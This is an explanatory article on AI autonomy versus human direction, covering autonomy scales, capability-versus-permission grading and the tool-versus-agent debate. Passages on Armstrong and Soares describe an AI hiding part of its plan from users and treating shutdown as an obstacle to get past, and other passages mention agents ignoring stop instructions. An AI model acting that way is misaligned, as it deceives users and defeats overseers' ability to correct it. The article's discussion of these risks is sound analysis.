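# Will AI systems act on their own or stay under human direction? Autonomy and its relation to capability

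## What separates a tool from an agent, and ability from permission

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that receives a goal from a person and takes actions towards it, choosing the steps itself. Most current agents consist of a large language model (a program that produces text, code or commands) and ordinary software that lets the model open web pages, edit files, run programs or send messages. An AI tool can use the same model, but it returns an answer or a draft and leaves every action to the person.

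It is an open question whether AI systems will mostly carry out whole tasks that people hand over to them, or mostly serve as tools that a person directs step by step. It is also unclear whether they will work independently as soon as they are capable enough, or only once other conditions are met, such as reliability, trust or permission. These two questions are easy to confuse because, in everyday use, "autonomous AI" covers both what a system can do and what people let it do.

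### One trip, booked three ways

Suppose a traveller has to be in Lisbon for a conference in March. They could ask an AI system for options, get a list of two flights and a hotel, and then go to the airline's website and pay. Or the system could fill in the booking forms, show the total and wait for approval. Or the traveller could write "get me to the conference for under €900", and the system could book the trip without asking for approval and send a confirmation email.

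The system that lists flights is a tool. The other two are agents because they act on the airline's website themselves. They differ from each other in autonomy, the degree to which a system works without human involvement. All three could have the same capability, which is how well a system performs a task when people allow it to try. Only the traveller who wrote one line and waited has fully delegated the job, which means handing over the whole task and judging the result. If that traveller had written back halfway through to ask for an aisle seat, that would have been an intervention, which means correcting or redirecting an agent while it works.

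Researchers and companies do not all draw the lines here. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" and set two companies' wordings side by side. OpenAI's turns on accomplishing tasks independently for the user, Anthropic's on the model directing its own process. A fixed script that books the cheapest flight every Monday would arguably pass the first and would fail the second. A stricter test comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 products. To enter it, a system had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into parts, change things in its environment and cope with under-specified instructions. In practice that meant at least three actions in a row without help, and write access to a computer. (Engineers also use "tool" for the functions an agent calls, such as a browser or a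 payment form. Here the word always means an AI system that leaves the acting to a person.)

"Autonomy" is a more confusing term than "agent". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that it usually means either the absence of human oversight or the ability to act in and adapt to a complex environment. In the second sense autonomy is itself a capability, so whether it depends on anything besides capability is an open question only in the first sense. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) develops the first sense, treating autonomy as a feature of a particular deployment, produced jointly by the model's behaviour, the user's supervision habits and the product's design. The same model can therefore be highly autonomous in one deployment and barely autonomous in another.

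How much an agent can access is also separate from how autonomously it acts. A program that does sums in the background all day, with access only to a calculator, is very autonomous and nearly harmless. An agent with access to a browser, a credit card and the traveller's inbox could do far more damage if the traveller carelessly approved a single action, even if it asked for approval before every click.

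### Five roles for the user

Later writers on agents most often adopt the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and to the levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues define each level by what is left for the user to do. Their example is a research report on the economic effects of generative AI, and the last column of the table below sets it in Lisbon.

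| Level | User's role | What the user still does | The Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work, and calls on the agent for help | The traveller searches; the agent summarises hotel reviews on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | The traveller books the flight while the agent looks for a hotel |
| 3 | Consultant | Supplies preferences and direction | The agent plans the trip and asks whether a 6 a.m. departure is worth the saving |
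| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent has chosen everything and needs a yes before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can only switch the agent off | The confirmation arrives |

Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart, since the agent contacts the user in both. At level 3 it asks for the user's judgement on an open question, while at level 4 it has already decided and asks for confirmation. So an agent that waits for approval before paying can still be at level 4, one step from the top of the scale, because it has already done nearly all of the thinking. At level 5, the user can change the agent's course only with an emergency stop. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and for work so complex that a person stepping in would make it worse.

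Their central claim is that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a strong agent to consult the user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-bounded job. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Each AutoGen agent has a setting that determines whether it asks for human input after every step, only at termination, or never. Changing this setting greatly changes the system's autonomy without changing the model.

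The claim holds better for lowering autonomy than for raising it. A developer can always add a checkpoint, but removing one from an agent that needs it leaves the agent running alone and failing. The method that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy reflects this limit. In an "assisted evaluation", testers first run the agent with no help, then add user involvement round by round until it passes a set success threshold. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. Because that level depends heavily on how good the agent is, the procedure comes closer to measuring how much autonomy the agent can handle than how much its designer chose.

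A smaller problem is that their "user" may be another AI system, so an agent that consults a second agent at every turn scores low on their scale even if no person takes part. In a forecast about human direction, those cases have to count as high autonomy.

### What capability unlocks

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) first grades AI systems' progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how well and how broadly they perform. It then adds a six-level scale of autonomy: no AI, AI as tool, as consultant, as collaborator, as expert and as agent. "Consultant" here means an AI that waits until someone calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the human's role when the AI leads.

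Each level of autonomy requires a minimum level of capability. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become likely only with systems that match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks, or that surpass everyone. In their account, progress in capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy, but people choose whether to use it. They point out that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, someone learning to drive or giving a driving test will want one that does not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also interprets the framework as grading autonomy on its own dimension, not as part of a system's generality.

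The two papers disagree less than their framing suggests. Both allow for a very capable system under close human control. They seem to disagree about whether a weak agent can act alone, but much of that disagreement disappears if capability means capability at the specific task. Morris and colleagues expect general systems to be uneven and to unlock higher autonomy first on the tasks they are good at. On that view, autonomy spreads task by task, and agents could take over booking flights years before they take over negotiating leases.

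At the top level of autonomy, an AI "as an agent" must by definition act in line with what people want without constant oversight, and must know when to consult them. Morris and colleagues consider knowing when to consult people a capability and want tests of general intelligence to include it, but others might classify it under reliability or trust. Whether autonomy has a barrier separate from capability therefore depends partly on how one classifies this trait. Naming the possible barriers one at a time avoids this problem.

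### Scoring ability and permission apart

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil, come closest to separating ability from permission in a working organisation. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, they give every system two grades. The capability level runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The allowed autonomy level runs from A1 to A5, with nicknames for what the human does: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". Reviewers grade capability first, and that grade caps the autonomy they may consider. They then assess the risk and choose a lower level if it is unacceptable. A system too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign. The scheme is modelled on ordinary employment, where a person fully able to sign a contract may still need a manager's signature.

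Two deployed systems are allowed to do less than they can. One finds gaps in sensor data from drilling, works out the cause and launches a repair job. Zheng and colleagues grade it C4, able to plan and finish open-ended work from a goal, but run it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential steps, because a bad repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who work through some 20,000 field reports a year. It is graded C3, able to carry out tasks that people define, but the company holds it at A2, where it only advises, because its conclusions can't be checked against an outside record and a mistake in sizing equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

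This is good evidence that a system can be permitted to do less than it is able to do, but much weaker evidence that permission is a separate barrier. The examples come from one company, the people who designed the scheme also assigned the grades, and nearly every reason they give for holding back concerns what happens when the system is wrong. They also limit each component of the data system to three or four reasoning steps because language models become less reliable over longer chains. If the system made no errors, most of the stated case for the lower grade would disappear. Zheng and colleagues expect some tasks to move up a level as automatic checking improves.

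Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy it gets in practice a "deployment overhang". The term covers more than the limits set by company rules. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action by default, so some of any gap may come from users who have never changed the default.

### Four things that could hold autonomy back

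An agent that stops and waits for approval looks the same to an observer whatever the reason. It may be unable to continue, it may make too many errors to be allowed to continue, or it may only be following a rule. Telling these reasons apart requires removing the rule without changing the model, or improving the model without changing the rule. Records of ordinary use rarely show either change in isolation.

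A lack of skill at long tasks could explain why people still direct AI agents, without any separate barrier. A model may search flights well but fail to carry a trip booking through the visa form and the hotel deposit. The usual measure of this skill is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, given as the time the task takes a skilled human. If skill is what holds agents back, people should hand over longer jobs soon after each model that can do them appears, and agents given tasks beyond their horizon should fail. It would count against this explanation if models finished long tasks in tests but people kept directing those tasks by hand. However, tests can overstate skill. The evaluation group METR, which produces the best-known estimates, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when graders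 judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. People may therefore keep directing some of these tasks because of a lack of skill that the tests missed.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, and how limited the damage is when it fails. Few people would give their credit card to an agent that books the right flight four times in five. Reliability would be a separate barrier if average scores rose while rare, serious or unpredictable failures stayed about as common, but not if it improved in step with capability. METR leans towards the second view because the trends at 50% and 80% success look very similar, and it expects the same at higher rates. But nobody has measured well the high success rates that matter most for leaving an agent alone with a credit card. METR reports no horizon at 99%, since that would take many more very short tasks, and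 a few faulty ones could swing the result.

Permission is what users, companies or the law allow a system to do without approval. An agent that has proved dependable at a job but still may not do it alone would be evidence that permission is a barrier separate from ability. Liability, professional rules or habit could keep such a limit in place. So could a view like the one *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) defends, that risk rises as people cede control. Limits that disappear as soon as an agent has a good record, or that people lift and then restore after failures, would be evidence against a separate barrier, because in both cases the limits depend on reliability.

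The remaining criterion is whether a system pursues goals of its own, and some writers define this so strictly that no booking agent could qualify. The top level of the autonomy scale in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) requires a system to act on intrinsic motivation. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls what today's agents do "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because they set no norms for themselves. That may well be right as philosophy, but it has little bearing on whether the agent or the traveller books the flight, since the traveller supplied the goal. Staufer and colleagues explicitly define autonomy as automation without a human in the loop, not as independent will.

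An AI's lack of its own goals would limit delegated work only if agents finished each assignment and then sat idle because nobody could specify the next one. Agents that complete whole projects on goals set by people would be evidence against such a limit. The more practical worry is that an agent will act outside its instructions. One that booked a trip nobody had asked for, or kept working after its user told it to stop, would give people a reason to withdraw permission. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat capability, autonomy and access as distinct conditions and note that a capable system need not seek power or resist intervention. Whether a given system does either needs to be tested.

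In late 2026, the most advanced coding agents can plan and finish open-ended work from a stated goal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still classes a typical one as a "delegated" agent, meaning one that starts from a person's instruction. Zheng and colleagues expect most workplace systems to stay at the levels where a person directs or supervises them. There is dispute over how long a job agents can finish alone outside tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's internal records to argue that it is far shorter than forecasts built on METR's measurements imply.

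## Arguments that tools will give way to agents, and the replies

Writers on AI risk were debating whether the most capable systems would be tools or agents long before any AI system could book a trip from a one-sentence request. Tests and usage records can show how far agents have advanced, but whether the trend will continue depends on its causes, and most of the proposed explanations date from that earlier debate.

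The arguments support different forecasts. Some are reasons to expect that companies will build agents, others that people will stop supervising them, and a few that agents will acquire goals nobody gave them. Someone could consistently expect every office to use agents and a person to check their work.

### Google Maps as a model for AI

The best-known case for tools is Karnofsky's (2012) *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. The institute expected a superhuman AI to reshape the world in pursuit of some goal, and wanted to work out in advance how to make that goal a good one. Karnofsky objected that the institute had assumed such an AI would be an agent.

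The counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains the calculation to the user, including the alternatives and the likely consequences. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can leave out the instruction to act.

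Karnofsky believed AI systems could nearly always work as tools, because almost all existing software could. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score for each. He therefore thought the tool should be the "default picture" of artificial general intelligence. He also suggested, less confidently, that intelligence itself consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any.

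If the tool needed more data, it would recommend collecting some, and people would decide whether to do so. They could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. So even the original case for tools allowed for more autonomy, one kind of action at a time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied within weeks in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that a system that only proposes plans might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was obviously safe or simple. He argued that much of the difficulty lies in getting the system to explain its plans. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may be unable to check that the protein will fold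 as predicted.

Requiring plans to be understandable creates another problem, because the system must choose its words for their effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. The example is contrived, but it shows that giving an answer is a way of acting on the world.

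Yudkowsky's other point, which matters more for a forecast, is that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without input from their owners, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how much software works like Google Maps because they notice the software they interact with directly. Elsewhere, human advice usually costs too much or adds too little, and programs that depend on it mostly do so because they cannot yet do some part of the job themselves.

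This is a good answer to the claim that software is naturally advisory, but it is a weaker guide to general-purpose agents. A fuel controller has one narrow job, and engineers can test it across nearly all the conditions it will meet. Nobody can test a general-purpose agent that thoroughly, because it might book flights in the morning and draft a lease in the afternoon.

Karnofsky later moved towards Yudkowsky's side. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) gives two reasons. The first was technical. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and modern neural networks looked very hard to inspect, which undermined the idea of a tool that shows its reasoning. The second was that AI researchers who criticised Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had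 not used the tool–agent distinction, though Karnofsky would have expected them to if it were a decisive objection. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had some potential.

### One supervisor and twenty agents

The economic argument is that users will stop approving each step wherever they can, because they want the whole job done. Someone who needs to be in Lisbon on Tuesday has little use for a list of flights except as a way to get there. If an AI system can do the whole job, approving each step takes time that the system was supposed to save. As the system gets faster and cheaper, the user's time becomes most of the cost.

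Suppose a supervisor takes 30 seconds to read and approve each action an agent proposes. In eight hours without a break, the supervisor can approve 960 actions. Twenty agents that each propose one action a minute would propose 9,600 in the same time. The company can leave the agents idle for nine-tenths of the day, hire nine more supervisors, or have the one supervisor spend three seconds on each action, which is too little time to review it properly.

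Waiting for human approval limits faster agents more. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a single agent needs 60 seconds for an action and waits 30 for approval, each step takes 90 seconds. Making the agent ten times faster cuts the step to 36 seconds, five-sixths of which is approval. Even with an infinitely fast agent, each step would take 30 seconds, so the process can never run more than three times as fast as it did at the start. Without approvals, the same tenfold improvement would make it ten times as fast.

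Human approval may also stop improving the result. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, sometimes as simple as clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern expects something similar elsewhere, as supervisors get out of practice and begin to introduce more errors than they fix.

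The best reply is that the arithmetic is correct but only rules out approving every action. If the twenty agents submit plans of 50 actions each, the supervisor receives 192 plans a day and can spend two and a half minutes on each. Alternatively, if only one action in ten could do lasting harm, and software can reliably pick those out, the supervisor has to approve 960 actions a day, which is exactly as many as they have time for. Picking them out reliably is hard, because a step that looked routine can cause harm. Still, both arrangements keep a person in charge of the decisions that matter most, and they resemble the "approver" level in the scale by Feng and colleagues.

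Chess is also an unusually favourable case for the machine. Its rules are fixed, the board contains all the relevant information, and everyone can see who won. By contrast, a travel agent's client may have forgotten to mention a bad knee that makes the cheap hotel on the hill the wrong choice.

Gwern also qualifies the conclusion, arguing that people will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools, and that law, fear of rare disasters or the chance that many copies will fail together could slow or stop adoption. So the economic argument gives strong reason to expect pressure towards agents, but does little to show where they will replace tools. That depends on how burdensome checking is compared with how damaging an error would be, which differs from task to task.

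### Are agents also more intelligent?

Gwern puts more weight on a technical argument. To learn and reason well, a system has to decide what to pay attention to, how long to think, which examples to study and which experiments to run. These are all choices among actions. A system that has learned to make them well gets better answers from the same resources, so it will be more intelligent than one that cannot make them, even if its only job is to answer questions. Yudkowsky had made an early version of this argument, that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky quoted the passage, which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, and found it too vague to count against the example of Google Maps.

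Gwern's version is more specific and draws on statistics. A medical trial that examines its results as they arrive can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. In another example, if each new customer joins one of *n* queues at random, the longest delay grows roughly as log *n* / log log *n*. If each customer looks at *d* queues and joins the shortest, it grows only as log log *n* / log *d*. Nearly all of that gain comes from letting customers choose between two queues instead of assigning them one at random.

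Another argument is a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can match a tool by only answering, and it can do better by acting where that helps. According to Gwern, this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. *AGI isn’t just a technology*, a forum post that accepts Gwern's case, adds that hard problems are easier for a system that sets its own subgoals, because it can work backwards from the goal and split the problem into parts.

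The weakness of the argument is its broad use of the word "action". Most of the actions on Gwern's list have no direct effect outside the computer. A model that decides which paragraph to reread, or how long to spend on a sum, makes a choice in the mathematical sense, but it doesn't send an email or pay for anything. A system that makes all of these choices is still a tool if it ends by handing a draft to a person, however much searching and planning went into the draft.

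Gwern answers that there is no sharp line between an algorithm and its environment. Even Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts when thousands of drivers follow its directions, and a system can do more as it controls more of the layers between itself and the world. This is clearly right for some work, such as chemistry, where a system that can order its own experiments will find out things that no system confined to published data could. Direct control of the outside world adds much less when the answer to a question is already in the documents.

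Large language models complicated the argument for both sides. They acquired broad knowledge by predicting a mostly fixed body of text, without choosing their data or acting on anything. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum discussion from about eleven years after the original exchange, one contributor thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". The contributor had expected so much general capability to require agency.

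A commenter on *AGI isn't just a technology* made the same complaint and blamed the theorists for not predicting the gap. Another commenter disputed that there was a gap, arguing that people pursuing goals wrote the training text, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate planning. This commenter added that somebody had connected OpenAI's model to a command line within weeks of the company offering access to it in June 2020. The complaint is fair about how the models gained their knowledge, but the second commenter is right that it then took little to make them act.

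### When the best advice is to let the AI do it

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which is smart and possibly powerful. Since the best plans use the best resources well, Armstrong concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan will be some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal".

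In an innocent case, a travel manager might ask a chatbot for the cheapest way to handle 300 bookings a month, and the chatbot might reply that it could make the bookings itself if it had access to the company's card. That might be excellent advice. Armstrong also had stranger cases in mind, in which a complicated plan turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or leads people to consult the tool so often that it is indirectly running things.

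The obvious objection is that a plan is only a proposal, which the travel manager can refuse. The manager can also ask for something limited, just as a driver who asks for directions to Tunbridge Wells gets a route and nothing more. One reply, in the discussion under Armstrong's post, is that telling the tool to suggest a plan and stop limits what it does after answering, but not what the plan contains. This is correct, but the person who reads the plan still decides whether to follow it.

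Armstrong also suggests that the tool might hide this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. Hiding it would require a system that puts the outcome ahead of informing its user. Karnofsky had defined a tool as a system without such a preference, so the argument for concealment applies only to a system that is already close to an agent.

A more likely route is that people turn tools into agents step by step, without any clever plan from the AI. One commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The travel manager lets the chatbot fill in forms in January and pay for train tickets in March, and by summer it is booking flights. This is Karnofsky's gradual removal of review steps, except that perhaps nobody is checking whether the chatbot's track record justifies each removal.

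### Long tasks and stubborn goals

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (Soares, 2023) links agency to the skill that time horizons measure. By Soares's definition, a system wants an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The definition covers only observable behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. A chess program that wins whatever its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense.

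Long tasks in the real world run into unforeseen obstacles. If a system is arranging a trip to Lisbon, the airline might cancel the flight, the hotel might ask for a passport scan and the bank might block the card. To finish the job, the system must keep returning to the goal and finding another way to reach it, rather than drifting to a new target at each setback. Soares concludes that skill at long tasks and goal-directed behaviour are more or less the same thing, and that it would be very surprising to get one without the other.

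Soares makes a separate claim, with what he admits is even less argument, that an AI's goal need not be the one its developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but it gave them a taste for good meals, warmth and admiration, and people with those tastes invented contraception. An AI might likewise pursue things that merely went along with success in training. If it was also very good at getting past obstacles, it would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle to get past.

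A little evidence links persistence to success at long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) treats persistence, dexterity and adaptability as abilities that come before such success, and measures them with simple generated tests. Scores on one adaptability test, modelled on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Three other tests correlated above 0.8. These results are preliminary, and newer models tend to improve at everything together, which produces high correlations between almost any two tests. The results also don't show where a model's goals come from.

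The best reply to Soares is that his definition of wanting is too easy to meet. Someone can ask a language model how to get to Lisbon, tell it about each new obstacle, and get a sensible way around it every time. Connected to a browser, the same model would book the trip and rebook it after a cancellation. By Soares's definition, the model wants the traveller to reach Lisbon, but the traveller can change that goal to Porto by typing another sentence. The argument for danger requires a goal that persists through new instructions, and skill at long tasks does not by itself give a model such a goal.

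A defender of Soares can answer that reality is too complicated to plan fully in advance. A chess player can't write out every move at the start of a game, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies. Something has to keep reacting to events, and whatever does so will be steering towards a result. Yet a model can answer "what should happen next?" a thousand times without any lasting preference about the outcome. Developers could also reward each hour of work for seeming sensible to a reviewer, instead of rewarding the success of a six-month project. Whether systems trained this way would perform much worse is an open question, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

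A critical review posted beneath Soares's essay adds that a system can pursue a long-term goal and also have a commitment to honesty or helpfulness that takes priority when the two conflict, as happens with people. The reviewer saw keeping humans in the loop as another way to avoid the problem, despite the economic pressure against it.

### Competition

All of these pressures get stronger if users and developers have rivals. If agents give their users an advantage and nobody can count on competitors to hold back, a company that involves a person in every decision will lose customers to one that doesn't, and an army that does so may lose battles. Restraint would be unstable even if everyone privately preferred it. Gwern saw this in the American drone programme, where a shortage of pilots and the pace of operations were turning human overseers into rubber stamps. By 2019, on Gwern's account,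 the Pentagon had moved in its papers from promising never to use fully autonomous drones to discussing weapons that people could audit afterwards.

Karnofsky addressed this argument in 2012 and did not really deny its premise. He argued that a programmer who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from doing so. Such measures make sense only if the pressure to release agents is real.

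In the discussion of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one reader compared relying on a voluntary preference for tools to asking physicists not to build the atomic bomb. Another replied that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, although it is apparently possible. The first reader answered that no one would gain from the most destructive weapons. In that respect, agents are much more like the atomic bomb, because whoever builds a good agent can sell it.

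But firms in competitive markets also suffer when they fail. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $440 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software sent out many mistaken orders. He argues that no firm of that kind could stay profitable with many humans in the loop, so people were slow to find the fault and step in. That is a fair explanation of why so few humans were involved, but Knight's shareholders would have been better off with a slower firm. Where mistakes are expensive and customers can see who made them, the more careful competitor may win. A rule requiring every firm in a market to have a person sign off also removes the advantage of skipping that step, at least within the law's jurisdiction.

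Such a rule would be easier to agree on if the participants wanted one. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argues that many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so little would change if the cautious ones withdrew. He therefore rejects the idea that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all want to slow down but none dares to. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, so he has an interest in this conclusion. If he is right, voluntary agreement would not be enough, and limits on agents would have to come from governments or customers.

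### Ways for AI to stay bounded

Eric Drexler set out the most developed alternative to a single, all-purpose agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI comes from research and development that produces systems for particular tasks. A large enough collection of these services, including some that develop new ones, could do anything a general agent could do, without any part needing long-range goals of its own. One service might search fares, another check visa rules and a third fill in forms, and each would stop when its task was complete.

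Many of Drexler's services act, so they are agents rather than tools in the sense used here. They have narrow assignments, limited resources and a definite end point. His picture therefore conflicts with the prediction that AI will have its own goals, but hardly with the prediction that people will delegate to it.

Drexler's account has held up only in part. Developers built a few general models rather than thousands of separate narrow systems, much as Gwern's argument would suggest, because one model that has learned many tasks turned out to be better at most of them. Yet people mainly use those models in the way Drexler described, for tasks that begin with a request and end with a result. It is uncertain how long this will last, because some tasks, such as managing a company's travel budget all year, require an agent that keeps running.

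Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed something closer to Karnofsky's tool. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use them to answer questions, both with estimates of uncertainty. It would not learn to imitate or please people, which Bengio and colleagues think could give it human-like goals.

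Yudkowsky's old objections apply to some extent, because people would still have to check answers they may not understand. Gwern's also apply if acting makes a system smarter. But a Scientist AI would have a use that Karnofsky's proposal lacked, because it could estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm and block the action if the probability was too high. It would then be working alongside agents, and would make it easier to leave them without a human supervisor. The proposal is mainly a plan for what people should build rather than a forecast that they will keep to tools.

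Anoush Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation, denies that AI systems are agents. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI the first technology to make decisions by itself. In Margaryan's humanist sense, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on its own conduct. Margaryan argues that current machines do none of this, so calling AI a rival or a collaborator credits it with agency that belongs to people, and can hide the people who design and control it.

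By this standard, a system that works alone all night and books forty trips is still a tool. The view is compatible with any amount of delegation, so it can't be used to predict how closely people will supervise AI. Margaryan also argues that AI should stay firmly under human control and serve human purposes. If enough people came to agree, that could affect law and custom, and so what agents are allowed to do. Margaryan's warning about growing dependence on these tools would make little sense if calling a system a tool guaranteed that a person stayed in charge.

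The case for slow change does not depend on what AI is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capability will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in high-stakes fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

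Kapoor and colleagues don't think every such delay is wise. They criticize resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans", and bans on legal advice from AI. If they are right about the cars, permission is lagging behind reliability. They want institutions to change so that the benefits arrive sooner, for instance through faster drug testing. Their forecast is therefore mostly about pace, and it leaves room for far more delegation eventually.

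They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they first tested leading agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. If that gap lasts, people would hand over easily checked tasks first and keep directing the rest, regardless of what their institutions allowed.

The argument from institutions is strongest for hospitals, courts and large firms. It is much weaker for an individual programmer, who can let a coding agent run all afternoon without anyone's approval. New companies can also design their work around agents from the start, without waiting for existing departments to reorganise. The average pace of change across the economy could hide faster change among such programmers and companies.

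### What training since 2024 has settled

The case for agents is easier to judge once its predictions are separated.

| Argument | Companies will build agents | People will leave them unsupervised | Agents will have goals of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents save human time | Yes | Where checking costs more than the errors it prevents | No |
| Choosing actions makes systems smarter | Yes | No prediction | No |
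| A tool's best plan is to become an agent | Yes, if people follow the advice | Only if the plan calls for it | Only by assuming preferences at the start |
| Skill at long tasks brings goal-directed behaviour | Takes this for granted | No prediction | Yes, on Soares's further claim |
| Competition punishes restraint | Yes | Yes, unless failures cost more than delays | No |

Training practice has confirmed the prediction in the "build" column. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), collects statements from AI companies. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to them. According to the page, companies are building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. This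 is the economic argument, which does not depend on a tool scheming.

Recent training methods fit Gwern's account fairly well. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, developers have commonly taken models that learned from text and trained them further by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reaching correct results over many steps. Increasingly, the models use browsers, command lines and other software during this training. Gwern had called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Newer models also vary how long they think about a problem, which is one of the internal choices on Gwern's list. But their broad knowledge came first, from text, which no one would have expected from the strongest reading of the technical argument.

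Karnofsky's 2012 picture has proved less accurate as a description of how AI works internally. A language model does not produce a scored table of possible actions that its user can inspect. The separation between proposing and acting survives mainly in the products, where a coding agent pauses before running a command unless the user has switched the pause off.

In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, another contributor proposed a five-year test. They would admit to having been very wrong if leading systems were still basically autocomplete by then, unable to take long series of actions without humans in the loop, and nobody had coordinated to prevent this. That deadline falls around 2028, and coding agents already take such series of actions in 2026. The other verdict in that discussion came close to calling the contest a draw, though its author did expect AI to become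 more agentic eventually. That verdict was reasonable at the time but no longer is.

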